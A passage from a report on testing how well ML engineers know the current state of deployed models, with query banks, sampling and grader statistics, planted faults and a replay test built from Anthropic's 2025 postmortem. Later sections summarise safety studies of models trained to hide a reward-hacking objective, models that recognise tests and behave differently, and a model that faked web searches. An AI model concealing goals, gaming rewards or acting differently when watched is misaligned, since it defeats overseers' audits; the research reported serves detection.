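Engineers who use coding agents also need to know what the agents have changed. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who use such agents. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it in progress and reviewed the results. Twelve worked at one large technology company, and the study covered software development rather than live models. Still, it suggests a useful Level 1 query: "Which changes has an agent made to the pipeline since your shift began?"

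A finished analysis, like the one Endsley and colleagues did with airline pilots, would need several rounds of interviews with engineers who run this model.

### Eight queries for a fraud model

A small query bank based on the draft might begin like this:

| Level | Query | Answer options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which version of the model is serving most traffic? | The four latest versions |
| 1 | How does the number of payments in the past hour compare with the same hour last week? | Lower, about the same, higher |
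| 1 | Which data source is more than a day out of date? | Five sources, or none |
| 2 | On which customer group has the false-alarm rate risen most this week? | Six groups, or none |
| 2 | What is the main cause of any change in the number of alerts since yesterday? | Different payments, a new version or setting, faulty data, no real change |
| 2 | How does the newest version compare with the previous one on similar payments? | Better, worse, no clear difference |
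| 3 | If today's traffic mix continues, will the alert volume exceed the review team's capacity by Friday? | Yes, no |
| 3 | Will the next scheduled retraining use data that the team already knows is faulty? | Yes, no, there is no such data |

Several of the queries allow for the possibility that nothing is wrong, because asking which data source had failed would tell the engineer that one had. "About the same" needs a tolerance, such as within 10% of last week's figure.

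Some of the terms need definitions. For example, the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine payments that the model flags, but an engineer could take it to mean the share of alerts that are false. Suppose the model flags 1,000 of 100,000 genuine payments by students, along with 250 frauds. The false-alarm rate is 1%, but 80% of the alerts are false. If the number of frauds it catches doubles to 500, the false-alarm rate stays at 1% but the share of false alerts falls to 67%. An engineer using the wrong definition would think the model had become less likely to flag genuine payments.

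The query about Friday also needs work, because "capacity" could mean the number of alerts that reviewers can handle in a day or the number that can wait in their queue. Suppose the reviewers can clear 1,000 alerts a day and their queue can hold 1,500. On Tuesday evening, 700 alerts are waiting, and the model is producing 1,300 a day. The queue will grow by 300 a day, to 1,000 on Wednesday, 1,300 on Thursday and 1,600 on Friday, over the limit. An engineer who knows only how many alerts the model produces can't work this out.

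A better version would be "If payments continue at today's volume and mix, on which day will the review queue first exceed 1,500?" The options could be Wednesday, Thursday, Friday, and "later or never", which reduces the chance of guessing correctly from one in two to one in four. The question also includes the limit, which rarely changes, so the answer depends on knowing the current situation. The condition at the start lets the designer calculate the right answer for Friday even if the engineer changes the threshold on Wednesday.

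### Queries that test something else

An ML specialist could easily write a query such as "What happens to the number of false alarms if the threshold is lowered?" On any given set of payments, the number will rise or stay the same, because the model will still flag every payment it flagged before. Any competent engineer could answer this without knowing the deployed model's current state. A query about current state would be "Is the threshold higher than, lower than or the same as it was on Monday?"

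Queries that test knowledge of this particular model but not of its current state are harder to spot. If new customers have had the highest false-alarm rate for two years, an engineer who has not looked at the figures for a month can still name that group, so the query above is about the largest rise this week. Even the query about the live version reveals little if the version has not changed for three months, although it becomes useful during a release.

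The designer can check for both faults before the test begins. The designer can give the queries to ML engineers from outside the company. With seven answer options, guessing gives the right answer about 14% of the time, so a much higher score means that general knowledge is enough. The designer can also ask engineers who know the model but have just returned from two weeks' leave. If they usually answer a query correctly, the query probably tests their mental model or concerns something that seldom changes.

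Engineers, like pilots, can also get a query wrong because no display shows the answer. Only four of the seven focus groups in the study by Leest and colleagues tracked measures separately for different groups of customers or users. An engineer in the other three might have needed a special analysis to say where false alarms had risen most.

### Interrupting engineers at work

The bank cannot stop payments while its engineer answers queries. Even if it could, several freezes in an hour would be of little use. A fraud model may change very little in that time, so the tests need to be days apart.

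One option is to interrupt the engineer during an ordinary shift. Chopra, Govindan and colleagues (2014) tested clinicians in a similar way in *Do Clinicians Know Which of Their Patients Have Central Venous Catheters?* These catheters are tubes that doctors place in large veins and should remove when the patient no longer needs them. Researchers at three US hospitals checked whether each patient had one of two types of catheter, then asked the patient's clinicians. Of the 425 clinicians asked about patients who had a catheter, 90 (21.2%) did not know it was there. This was in effect a freeze probe with a single Level 1 query, and it needed no simulator.

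At the bank, a colleague could take over the alerts while the engineer spends about ten minutes away from the desk answering 12 queries. The test has to come at an unpredictable time. If every engineer had exactly one test a week, anyone who reached Friday without one would know it was coming. The designer could instead give each engineer a one-in-five chance of a test each working day, at a random hour. This averages one test a week, and an engineer who has not had one by Friday is no more likely to have one that day than on any other.

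Green and colleagues warn that interrupting a real mission may be disruptive or even dangerous. An on-call ML engineer can usually spare ten minutes, but not during a serious incident. But if the bank always postpones tests during incidents, the tests will miss the busiest periods, as SPAM can.

Serious faults are also rare. If one is present 5% of the time, an engineer tested every week will be tested during a fault only two or three times a year, so the tests will mostly show whether engineers keep up with routine changes. The queries may also prompt engineers to check something they had neglected, which is good for the bank but could raise their scores the following week.

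### Replaying a recorded incident

The designer can also show engineers a recording of the dashboards, alerts and messages from a past incident, and stop it without warning. The designer can choose an incident that tests important knowledge, and every engineer sees the same one. By the time of the test, the bank may also know which payments were fraudulent.

Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, used radar and radio recordings to replay the ten minutes before 14 real errors, in which aircraft had come closer together than the rules allow, to 20 working air traffic controllers. Each controller watched up to three replays. The screen went blank two minutes before each error and again when it happened, a pattern the controllers could have noticed after the first replay. The controllers then marked the aircraft on an empty map and answered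 queries about them, and the researchers scored the answers against the recorded data. For example, an altitude was correct if it was within 300 feet of the recorded value.

On average, the controllers reported 67% of the aircraft present. Of the aircraft they reported, they gave the correct altitude for 60% and the correct speed for only 28%. Yet they identified 86% of the pairs that were already too close together or soon would be. This suggests that they concentrated on the most important risk and paid less attention to other details. But Endsley and Rodgers did not penalise controllers for naming pairs that were not in danger, so someone who named every pair would have scored 100%. Controllers did raise false alarms about the weather, wrongly thinking in 39% of cases that it was affecting traffic or soon would. A test of ML engineers should likewise include cases in which nothing is wrong.

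Endsley and Rodgers acknowledge that people may be less aware of a situation when they watch it than when they control it. This is less of a problem for ML engineers, whose normal work is mostly supervision. But they also investigate when they notice something odd. The engineers in the study by Shankar and colleagues divided the data in different ways to find out what the errors had in common. Engineers couldn't do this with a video of a dashboard, so the bank would have to keep the underlying records in a form they can search during the replay.

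Time compression is a bigger difficulty. If a week of records plays in an hour, a fault that took three days to develop will appear in about 26 minutes. An engineer who notices it during the replay might still have missed it over three days of meetings and other work. A replay is therefore better for testing whether a dashboard makes a fault visible than for testing whether engineers normally keep track of their model. The designer should also choose an incident that the engineers do not remember, perhaps from before they joined the team.

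### Simulating the whole service

The closest equivalent to a flight simulator is a copy of the model that processes artificial or recorded payments. Engineers could roll it back or change the threshold, see the effects, and continue after each freeze. The designer could introduce faults without harming customers, test decisions as well as knowledge, and include the incidents that the bank would exclude from tests at work.

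Many companies already have part of what a simulation would need. Some organisations in the study by Shankar and colleagues tested new models in an isolated environment before releasing them to customers. Such environments are normally used to test the model, and a simulation for engineers would also need realistic alerts, messages from other teams and a queue of reviewers. Some actions are also slow, such as retraining, which took three to four hours at one company. A simulation would have to skip ahead or provide a model prepared in advance.

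A simulation can also include only the problems its designers think of. Most bugs that engineers described to Shankar and colleagues were specific to one system, such as a corrupted default for missing values. The simulated model might also behave differently from the real one, because fraudsters change their methods in response to what the bank blocks.

Green and colleagues suggest a compromise for military tests. Operators leave the main exercise for a simulated mission that lasts less than a day and is simple enough for the testers to know the true situation throughout. An ML team could hold a similar session a few times a year. But people who know they are being tested will probably watch the dashboards more closely than usual, so only interruptions during ordinary work can show how much they usually know. A replay takes much less effort than a full simulation and is enough for comparing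 two dashboards.

### Hiding the dashboards or timing the answers

During an interruption, the designer can either hide the dashboards or, as in SPAM, leave them open and time the answers. Hiding them raises the situated-cognition objection, since an engineer has little reason to memorise a version name that is always on the screen.

But response time means less for an ML engineer than for an air traffic controller. A controller may have only seconds to separate two aircraft, so a slow search is dangerous. If a false-alarm rate has been rising for four days, it hardly matters whether an engineer takes five seconds or two minutes to find it. Whether the engineer would have looked without a query matters more. With the dashboards open, someone who didn't know the rate was rising might find it quickly and score well. An engineer could also ask an AI assistant, and the response time would then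 depend largely on the assistant.

The designer could use both methods in the same test. The engineer would first answer the queries with the screens off and rate their confidence in each answer. The screens would then come back on, and the engineer would answer again while the designer timed them. The round with the screens off should come first because after an open search the engineer would already have seen the answers.

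An engineer who says "I don't know" and then finds the answer in 20 seconds may be doing the job well. One who is confidently wrong is more worrying. If someone can't find the answer with the screens on, they may need training or the dashboard may be poor. A second round with the screens on would roughly double the length of the test, so the designer might use it for only some of the queries.

Engineers get information from chat messages, phones and each other as well as from screens, so the designer has to do more than turn off one screen to hide it. One participant told Leest and colleagues, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." The engineer should therefore take the test away from the desk and without a phone.

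### When nobody is expected to know everything

In many companies, the knowledge these queries cover is spread across several teams. In the focus groups run by Leest and colleagues, data engineers usually checked the quality of incoming data, while ML teams monitored the model's predictions. Business staff often set the rules that turned predictions into actions, and in one company analysts watched charts of the resulting decisions. An engineer who cannot say whether yesterday's customer data arrived complete may reasonably be relying on someone else.

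Hospital staff's knowledge of a patient can vary widely by role. *Awareness of peripheral IV catheters among nurses, physicians, and trainees* (Adzemovic, Govindan and colleagues, 2024) reports how often staff knew about the small tubes that nurses use to give drugs and fluids. Nurses were right about whether a patient had one 98.6% of the time, compared with 88.1% for senior doctors. Nurses were right about its exact location 67.7% of the time, while every other group was right less than 30% of the time. A nurse uses the tube and needs to know where it is, but a doctor may only need to know that it is there, so a single standard would be unfair to the doctors or too easy for the nurses.

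Before the test, the designer should decide who needs to know the answer to each query. The on-call engineer should know which version is live and whether the review queue is about to overflow, but may only need to know whom to ask about the quality of incoming data. The designer can test this with a query such as "Who can tell you now whether yesterday's customer data is complete?" The answer must be the person on duty today, not the responsible team, whose name seldom changes. SACRI's developers similarly gave each operator separate scores for their own area and for the whole plant.

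Measuring a team's combined knowledge can hide gaps in what each engineer knows. Suppose four people each have a 60% chance of knowing that a data source has failed. If their chances are independent, at least one of them will know 97% of the time (1 − 0.4⁴). But if only the on-call engineer is awake at three in the morning, the chance that this engineer knows is still 60%. In practice the team's figure would probably be lower than 97%, because people who use the same dashboard tend to miss the same things.

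A test in the first few hours of an on-call shift mostly measures the handover, because the incoming engineer depends on what the previous one passed on. If the test is not meant to measure the handover, the designer should wait, just as Endsley gave pilots a few minutes before the first freeze. New engineers may need longer. At one company in the study by Shankar and colleagues, new engineers followed an experienced colleague until they had learned which alerts mattered.

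### How large a query bank a team can use

A designer who wants to cover everything might write 105 queries, as many as SACRI has. Getting 30 answers to each, at 12 per freeze, would again take about 263 person-freezes (one person answering at one freeze). That would take about a year if the bank tested five engineers once a week, or five years if it tested only the engineer on call.

The tests would take only about 44 hours, at ten minutes each, but they have to be spread out because the model changes slowly. If the bank tested every engineer daily, many answers would be the same as the day before, and the engineers would remember them. Over a year, though, the bank may retrain the model many times, redesign its dashboards and replace some of the engineers. The December tests would then cover a changed system and some different engineers from the January tests.

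The number of person-freezes is proportional to the size of the bank:

| Queries in the bank | Person-freezes for 30 answers to each | Time with five engineers tested weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 263 | About a year |
| 48 | 120 | 24 weeks |
| 24 | 60 | 12 weeks |
| 12 | 30 | 6 weeks |

Comparing two dashboards doubles all of these times, because the designer needs 30 answers to each query with each dashboard. Even then, the comparison could reliably detect only large differences. The 30 answers would come from only five engineers. If answers from the same engineer to the same query have a correlation of 0.2, they provide about as much information about engineers in general as 15 independent answers. This matters less if the bank only wants to know about its own five engineers.

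A bank of 12 queries is quick to write, but the engineers would get every query at every test and would soon know what to prepare. With 24, each engineer would still get each query once every two weeks on average. The designer can make preparation harder by leaving a gap in some queries, such as "How has [an input] changed since yesterday?", and filling it at random. The versions can count as one query if they are about equally difficult.

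The designer could also keep all 105 queries but score them by topic. With seven topics, only 18 person-freezes, or around four weeks for five engineers, would give about 30 answers on each. But the designer would not learn which queries people got wrong. If engineers who know one fact about a topic are no more likely to know the others, as with the firefighters tested by Edgar and colleagues, the score would also depend heavily on which queries came up.

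For a team of five, about 24 queries with results every three months is a reasonable compromise. The designer should keep queries whose answers would change one of the engineer's decisions and drop those that are merely easy to mark. A bank this small will omit many ways the model could fail, and engineers could miss all of them without losing marks.

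## Establishing the correct answers for a deployed model

When a flight simulator freezes, its computer holds the aircraft's true altitude, but the bank has no complete record of its fraud model's state. The logs contain some of it, such as which version is live, but not how often the model is wrong. The test designer has to estimate the error rate from a sample, wait until the bank learns which cases were fraudulent, or plant a fault so that the correct answer is known in advance.

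### What the logs settle

The version, settings and prompt can be known exactly if the service records them with every request. A settings page is less reliable because it may show the version that someone chose to deploy while some servers are still running the previous one. For a model that scores payments, the log should contain the version that scored each payment, the threshold, the time and any missing inputs. A chat assistant's log should also include the full text of the system prompt.

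Many companies don't record all of this, or don't connect the records. Only one of the seven focus groups that Leest and colleagues ran described recording the version of the rules that turn predictions into actions. A participant said that the team did track versions, but that "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates it" with changes in the model's predictions. A designer would have to match the two by hand.

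Traffic figures are exact only for properties that arrive with the request, such as the amount and country of a card payment. A program has to infer the subject of a customer's message, so the share of messages about fees is an estimate.

The designer can also use logs to answer some questions about causes. Suppose the fraud model produced 1,000 alerts yesterday and 1,300 today, and a new version went live overnight. The designer can run the old version on today's payments. If it produces 1,250 alerts, 250 of the extra 300 are due to the change in payments and 50 to the new version. A fraud model normally gives the same inputs the same score, so this answer is exact if the bank has kept the inputs. A language model can respond differently each time, so the same comparison would give only an estimate.

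### Estimating how often a fault occurs

Suppose the bank also runs a chat assistant that states the wrong fee in 0.8% of its responses, and the designer reads 100 responses chosen at random. If a fault has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n responses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which here is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or 55%. Nearly half the time, the designer would see no wrong fees and might conclude that the assistant never misstates a fee.

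Measuring the rate takes far more reading. For a margin of error e with 95% confidence, the designer needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

responses. With p = 0.008 and e = 0.002 (0.2 percentage points), n is about 7,600. At half a minute each, that is 63 hours of reading, and a separate figure for each language or topic would need a sample of similar size for each one.

If the sample of n responses contains no faults, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence that the true fault rate is below about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, the fault rate. With 100 faultless responses, the rate could still be as high as about 3%, and ruling out a rate of 0.8% takes about 375.

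The rule of three assumes that whoever checks the responses will recognise the fault the first time it appears. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, were more cautious when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 ChatGPT responses. They assumed that OpenAI's automated audit would catch a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten kinds. The lowest rate they could rule out was therefore about 0.003%, compared with 0.0004% under the rule of three.

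Rare faults can matter because a model handles many more requests after release than in testing. *PosteriorBench* (2026) reports that sampling becomes impractical as a behaviour gets rarer, and studies algorithms that search for examples instead. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding one failure from estimating its probability. A search can answer whether the assistant can do something, which is a question that tests an engineer's mental model, but it can't answer how often the assistant did it that day.

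Better sampling can help with the second question. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. The company samples risky-looking content more heavily, then gives each of those items less weight in the estimate so that the extra sampling doesn't bias the result. Pinterest has done this daily for more than a year, so a company can keep its correct answers up to date even for a rare event.

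### Tolerance bands and measurement error

An engineer can answer correctly and still be marked wrong if the answer key is imprecise. Suppose the true rate is 0.8%, the key is estimated from 1,000 responses, and the designer accepts answers within 0.1 percentage points of the key. The key's standard error is about 0.28 points, so an engineer who answers 0.8% would be marked wrong about 60% of the time.

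The band should be at least as wide as the margin of error, which here is about 0.55 points either way. It is simpler to offer options that are far apart, such as "under 0.3%", "0.3% to 3%" and "over 3%".

Queries that compare several groups need even more data. Suppose the assistant has an error rate of 1% on each of six topics, and the designer samples 1,000 responses on each topic every week. If the rate on one topic rises to 1.5%, that topic will show the largest rise in the sample only about half the time. If the designer cannot tell from the data which of the leading answers is correct, they should drop the query before seeing the engineers' answers.

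### Graders that misjudge

Few companies will pay people to read 7,600 responses every week, so many use another language model as a grader. Recent studies mostly find that graders agree with people on about 85% to 95% of items. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), agreement was 86% on about 7,800 labels. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with people on 90% to 93% of answers from four models. It ranked the models in the same order as people did, but overstated their scores by an average of 1.44 percentage points. That error is small for models that score around 40%, but nearly twice the size of a 0.8% fault.

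When faults are rare, the most important figure is the grader's false-positive rate, the share of fault-free responses it flags. This rate can be high even when the grader usually agrees with human reviewers. *CheckerBench* (2026) compared Claude Opus 5 with the majority view of three people on six sets of 100 decisions about software-checking tools. The model agreed with the majority on 89 to 95 decisions in each set, but its false-positive rates, calculated from the published counts, ranged from about 3% to 19%.

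If θ is the true rate, r is the share of real faults that the grader catches and f is its false-positive rate, the grader will flag this share of responses:

rθ + f(1 − θ)

When faults are rare, the second term can be much larger than the first. Dobi and colleagues point out that if the true rate is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of only 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong. This is what happens to the wrong-fee fault with a grader that catches 90% of real cases:

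| Grader's false-positive rate | Share flagged when 0.8% are faulty | Share flagged when 1.6% are faulty | Flags that are right when 0.8% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 88% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 42% |
| 5% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 13% |
| 19% | 19.6% | 20.1% | 4% |

With a false-positive rate of 5%, the fault looks seven times as common as it is. If its true rate then doubles, the share of flagged responses rises by only about an eighth. An engineer who had noticed the doubling would probably be marked wrong, while one who answered "about the same" would be marked right.

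Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction. People label some of the responses to estimate r and f, and the true rate is then (share flagged − f) / (r − f). This works well for common outcomes, but for the wrong-fee fault the bank would need a very precise estimate of f. To get within 0.2 percentage points of the fault's true rate, it would have to measure f on about 62,000 responses that people had already found to be fault-free, eight times as many as people would have to read without a grader.

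It is better to use the grader to choose which responses people read. Out of 7,600 responses, a grader with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 430. People could check those, find about 55 real faults and add a small allowance for those the grader missed. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), people checked 600 posts that a grader had flagged as disclosing something about an AI agent's owner. They rejected 12% of the high-confidence flags and 41% of the medium-confidence flags. They also found six missed disclosures among 361 unflagged posts.

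A grader's accuracy can also change when the model it grades changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured r − f, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. In one biology comparison, applying the same correction to both models made the better one look worse. The bank should therefore recheck its grader after each release, when queries about the new version are also most useful.

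Adding more graders may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models repeated 56% of another grader's errors on a set of health questions, compared with the 28% expected if their errors were independent. The median verdict of the three was never more accurate than the best single grader.

Other graders miss faults because of how a company uses them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a coffee brand's ordering agent. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in a test set, but people found 23 distinct defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the grader flagged a suspected bug in 125, but the check that decided whether a conversation passed did not use these flags. A designer who relied on that check would have marked "no defects" as the right answer.

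Graders do better when the question is narrow. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), the grader only had to decide whether a finding matched a known security flaw. It agreed with two experts on 48 of 50 findings and wrongly accepted only one finding in the whole study.

People are also an imperfect standard, as the nuclear experts who prepared answer keys showed. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a grader agreed with people on 87% of judgements about whether a response broke a rule, and people agreed with each other on 89%. If two careful reviewers can't agree on whether a response is faulty, the designer should not expect an engineer to know how many responses were faulty.

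### Test sets unlike live traffic

A team may already have a test set with carefully checked answers, but the model's score on it can be a poor guide to what users are seeing, because test sets often concentrate on difficult cases. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 produced harassing content in response to 21% of prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, compared with 0.06% of responses in live traffic.

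A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own recorded runs, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional test sets as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

Replaying real conversations gives a closer match. Williams and colleagues took stored ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a newer model write another. The estimates differed from the rates seen after release by an average factor of 1.75. That is accurate enough for a query with widely spaced answer options, but not for one that requires a precise rate.

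The answer key also has to come from the same week as the probe. In the same study, rates of misbehaviour typically varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this.

### Labels that arrive late

Because fraud labels can be weeks late, an answer key based on recent payments can be badly wrong. If the fraud model misses 100 frauds on Monday, and cardholders have reported ten of them by Friday and 90 after two months, a key written on Friday would count only a ninth of the missed frauds that the later key would. The designer can ask about trends sooner by comparing payments at the same age, for example by counting only the frauds that cardholders reported within four days of payment.

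Some labels never arrive because the company acts on the model's predictions. If the bank blocks a payment, no cardholder will dispute it. One team in the study by Leest and colleagues kept "control traffic", for which the model made predictions but the company did not act on them. Other teams could not do this because of regulation or the consequences of mistakes. To keep control traffic, the bank would have to let some suspicious payments through and accept the losses.

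### Planting a fault safely

With a planted fault, the designer knows what changed and when. The bank should never plant one in the service that customers use, but it can do so in a copy:

1. Copy the model, its settings and its data pipeline into an isolated environment, and feed it recorded payments with the customers' identities removed.
2. Make sure that the copy cannot block payments, send messages or alert colleagues who are not taking part.
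3. Run the copy unchanged, and check that its dashboards match those of the real service for the same period.
4. Make one change, such as replacing missing values with −1 instead of 0, and measure its effects.
5. Store the details of the change and the correct answers where the engineers can't see them.
6. Run the test, with some sessions that contain no fault, and delete the altered copy afterwards so that nobody releases it by mistake.

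The fourth step is necessary because the designer knows the change but not its consequences. A new default value might add 200 alerts a day or none. Running the altered and unaltered copies on the same payments shows the difference.

AI agents are harder to copy because they act on other systems. Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate the tools that an agent calls. They gave this model the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, examples of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model, shown pairs of real and simulated runs, mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time. The rate was 11.6% without these aids, and guessing would give 50%.

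### Searching for an objective that researchers had planted

AI safety researchers have tested people who audit language models by planting behaviours in the models for them to find. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Marks and colleagues could grade each team's answer because they had planted the objective themselves. Four teams are too few to show how often auditors would succeed.

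People cannot repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so later researchers have used AI agents as auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of a language model. One version gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treated everyone else normally. An AI agent questioned each version and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58% when it also had the most helpful extra tool.

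The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. They used two training methods to plant a behaviour and two more to teach the model not to admit it. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51% of runs with the easiest combination of methods and 22% with the hardest, even though the 14 behaviours were the same.

Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks their model already had, so an auditor could report a real problem that was not in the answer key and be marked wrong. A copy of the bank's service will also contain unknown faults, so the designer should investigate unexpected answers before marking them wrong.

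These exercises test whether auditors can discover a lasting property of a model when they have time to investigate. That is closer to testing a mental model than situation awareness. To test awareness, the designer would plant a fault some hours before the freeze and find out who had noticed it during ordinary work.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Training a behaviour into a language model can leave traces that a natural fault would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 specially trained models with that of the originals. Even on unrelated text, the differences revealed what the training had been about. An AI agent that could see these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only question the models. Adding unrelated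 material to the training data removed most of the traces but sometimes weakened the planted behaviour.

The training can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe a model that had learned the planted behaviour but repeated itself in ordinary conversation. An engineer could tell something was wrong with such a model without noticing the planted fault. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that the behaviour appears only when it should, that the model keeps its general abilities and that its other outputs still look natural.

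Faults in settings and data are easier to make realistic, because the designer can create them the same way accidents do. An out-of-date table is the same whether someone left it there by mistake or on purpose. The bank's incident records are a good source of ideas, as are published cases such as the changes that made Claude Code worse. But both leave out faults that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest. Designers may also prefer a single sudden fault, whereas real faults can develop slowly or overlap.

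Scores will depend heavily on which faults the designer chooses, as they did in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Planted faults are therefore a fair way to compare two dashboards if the designer uses the same faults for both, but they can't show what share of real faults the engineers would notice.

### Sealed answers

If the correct answers will be known only later, the designer can record the engineers' answers now and mark them then. Someone outside the team should keep the engineers' answers so that nobody can change them. The designer should also decide in advance which data will be used to determine each correct answer, and on what date.

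Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, and fixed their final forecasts the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. For one kind of misbehaviour, using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual figure was 35.2. They also found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing the forecasts with, and published the results from before and after the corrections. Anyone who corrects a key in the bank should likewise keep the original marks.

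Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many of the rates had barely changed. An engineer who always answers "the same as last week" could do well for the same reason. The designer should calculate the score that strategy would get, because only a higher score shows that the engineer has been following the model.

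Williams and colleagues also used a scoring rule that needs no tolerance band. Adapted to a query, the engineer gives a rate, p. If the bank later finds K faults in N responses, the penalty is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)].

On average, the true rate receives the lowest penalty. If the bank finds eight faults in 1,000 responses, an answer of 0.8% receives a penalty of 46.6, compared with 49.1 for 1.6% and 56.3 for 0.1%. If it finds one fault in 125 responses, the gaps between these penalties are an eighth as large, so an imprecise answer key has less influence on the result.

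Some faults may stay hidden past the marking date, so the marking would penalise an engineer who suspected one and credit colleagues who had noticed nothing. The bank should therefore keep the sealed answers after marking them, in case an audit or a complaint a year later shows that the key was wrong.

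## A worked test built from published incidents

Once a company has traced a fault, it can publish the answers that a test designer didn't have while the fault was live. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, has enough detail for a replay test, including the dates, models and platforms involved and, for one fault, the share of requests affected.

### Three overlapping faults

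In August 2025, Anthropic's Claude models included Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5. Customers' software reached them through Anthropic's own Claude API or through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

On 5 August, a routing fault began sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming feature that would let the model take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. At first, the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, the way it shares requests among servers, and more requests went to the wrong servers. In the worst hour of 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had much more trouble than others.

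On 25 August, a wrong setting on some of the Claude API's servers began to corrupt responses. A user who asked a question in English might find Thai characters in the reply. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

At about the same time, new code for choosing each token triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The bug sometimes excluded the most likely token from the choice. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

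Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints apart from normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and released a fix for the routing fault on 4 September.

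### Queries for three freezes

The replay would show engineers the dashboards, release records and user complaints from 1 August onwards, and stop at the end of 10, 27 and 31 August. Only Anthropic has all these records, so an outsider could write the test but not run it in full. Because the postmortem is public, the designer should change the dates and model names.

| Freeze | Level | Query | Correct answer |
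|---|---|---|---|
| **10 August** | 1 | What share of Sonnet 4 requests is going to the wrong servers? (None, under 0.1%, 0.1% to 5%, over 5%) | 0.1% to 5% |
| | 2 | Are the resulting bad responses spread evenly among users, or do some users get many of them? | Some users get many |
| | 3 | If nobody changes the routing or load balancing, will this share fall, stay about the same or rise over the next week? | Stay about the same |
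| **27 August** | 1 | Which models on the Claude API are inserting characters from the wrong language? | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
| | 2 | What is the cause? (New weights, misrouted requests, a server setting, users' prompts) | A server setting |
| | 3 | If engineers correct this for the Opus models only, will Sonnet 4 still do it next weekend? | Yes |
| **31 August** | 1 | What share of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers in today's worst hour? (Under 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 10%, over 10%) | Over 10% |
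| | 2 | Why have complaints risen since 29 August? (A new model version, more users, load balancing, normal variation) | Load balancing |
| | 3 | If engineers reverse the load-balancing change tonight, will Sonnet 4 be free of known faults tomorrow? | No |

Some answers require inference. "Stay about the same" is correct for 10 August because Anthropic reports a rise only after the load-balancing change. Reversing that change on 31 August would not have fixed the original routing fault or stopped the corrupted responses, which continued until 2 September.

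A freeze on 25 August would have no reliable answer for Haiku 3.5, because Anthropic gives both 25 and 26 August as the release date of the code that triggered the compiler bug. The last freeze has to come at the end of 31 August because Anthropic doesn't say which hour of that day was the worst.

These queries reveal the faults. Anyone asked on 10 August about requests going to the wrong servers would look for them during the rest of the replay. The designer should therefore ask each participant the direct queries at only one freeze and end that person's replay there.

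### Scoring an invented engineer

In a second set of queries, the designer asks at each freeze whether the quality of a model's responses on a particular platform has changed since the same day of the previous week. These queries do not mention any fault. The last column below shows a fictional engineer's answers.

| Freeze | Model and platform | Correct answer | Invented engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
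| **10 August** | Sonnet 4, Claude API | Change | No change |
| | Opus 4, Claude API | No change | No change |
| | Haiku 3.5, Claude API | No change | No change |
| | Sonnet 4, Vertex AI | No change | No change |
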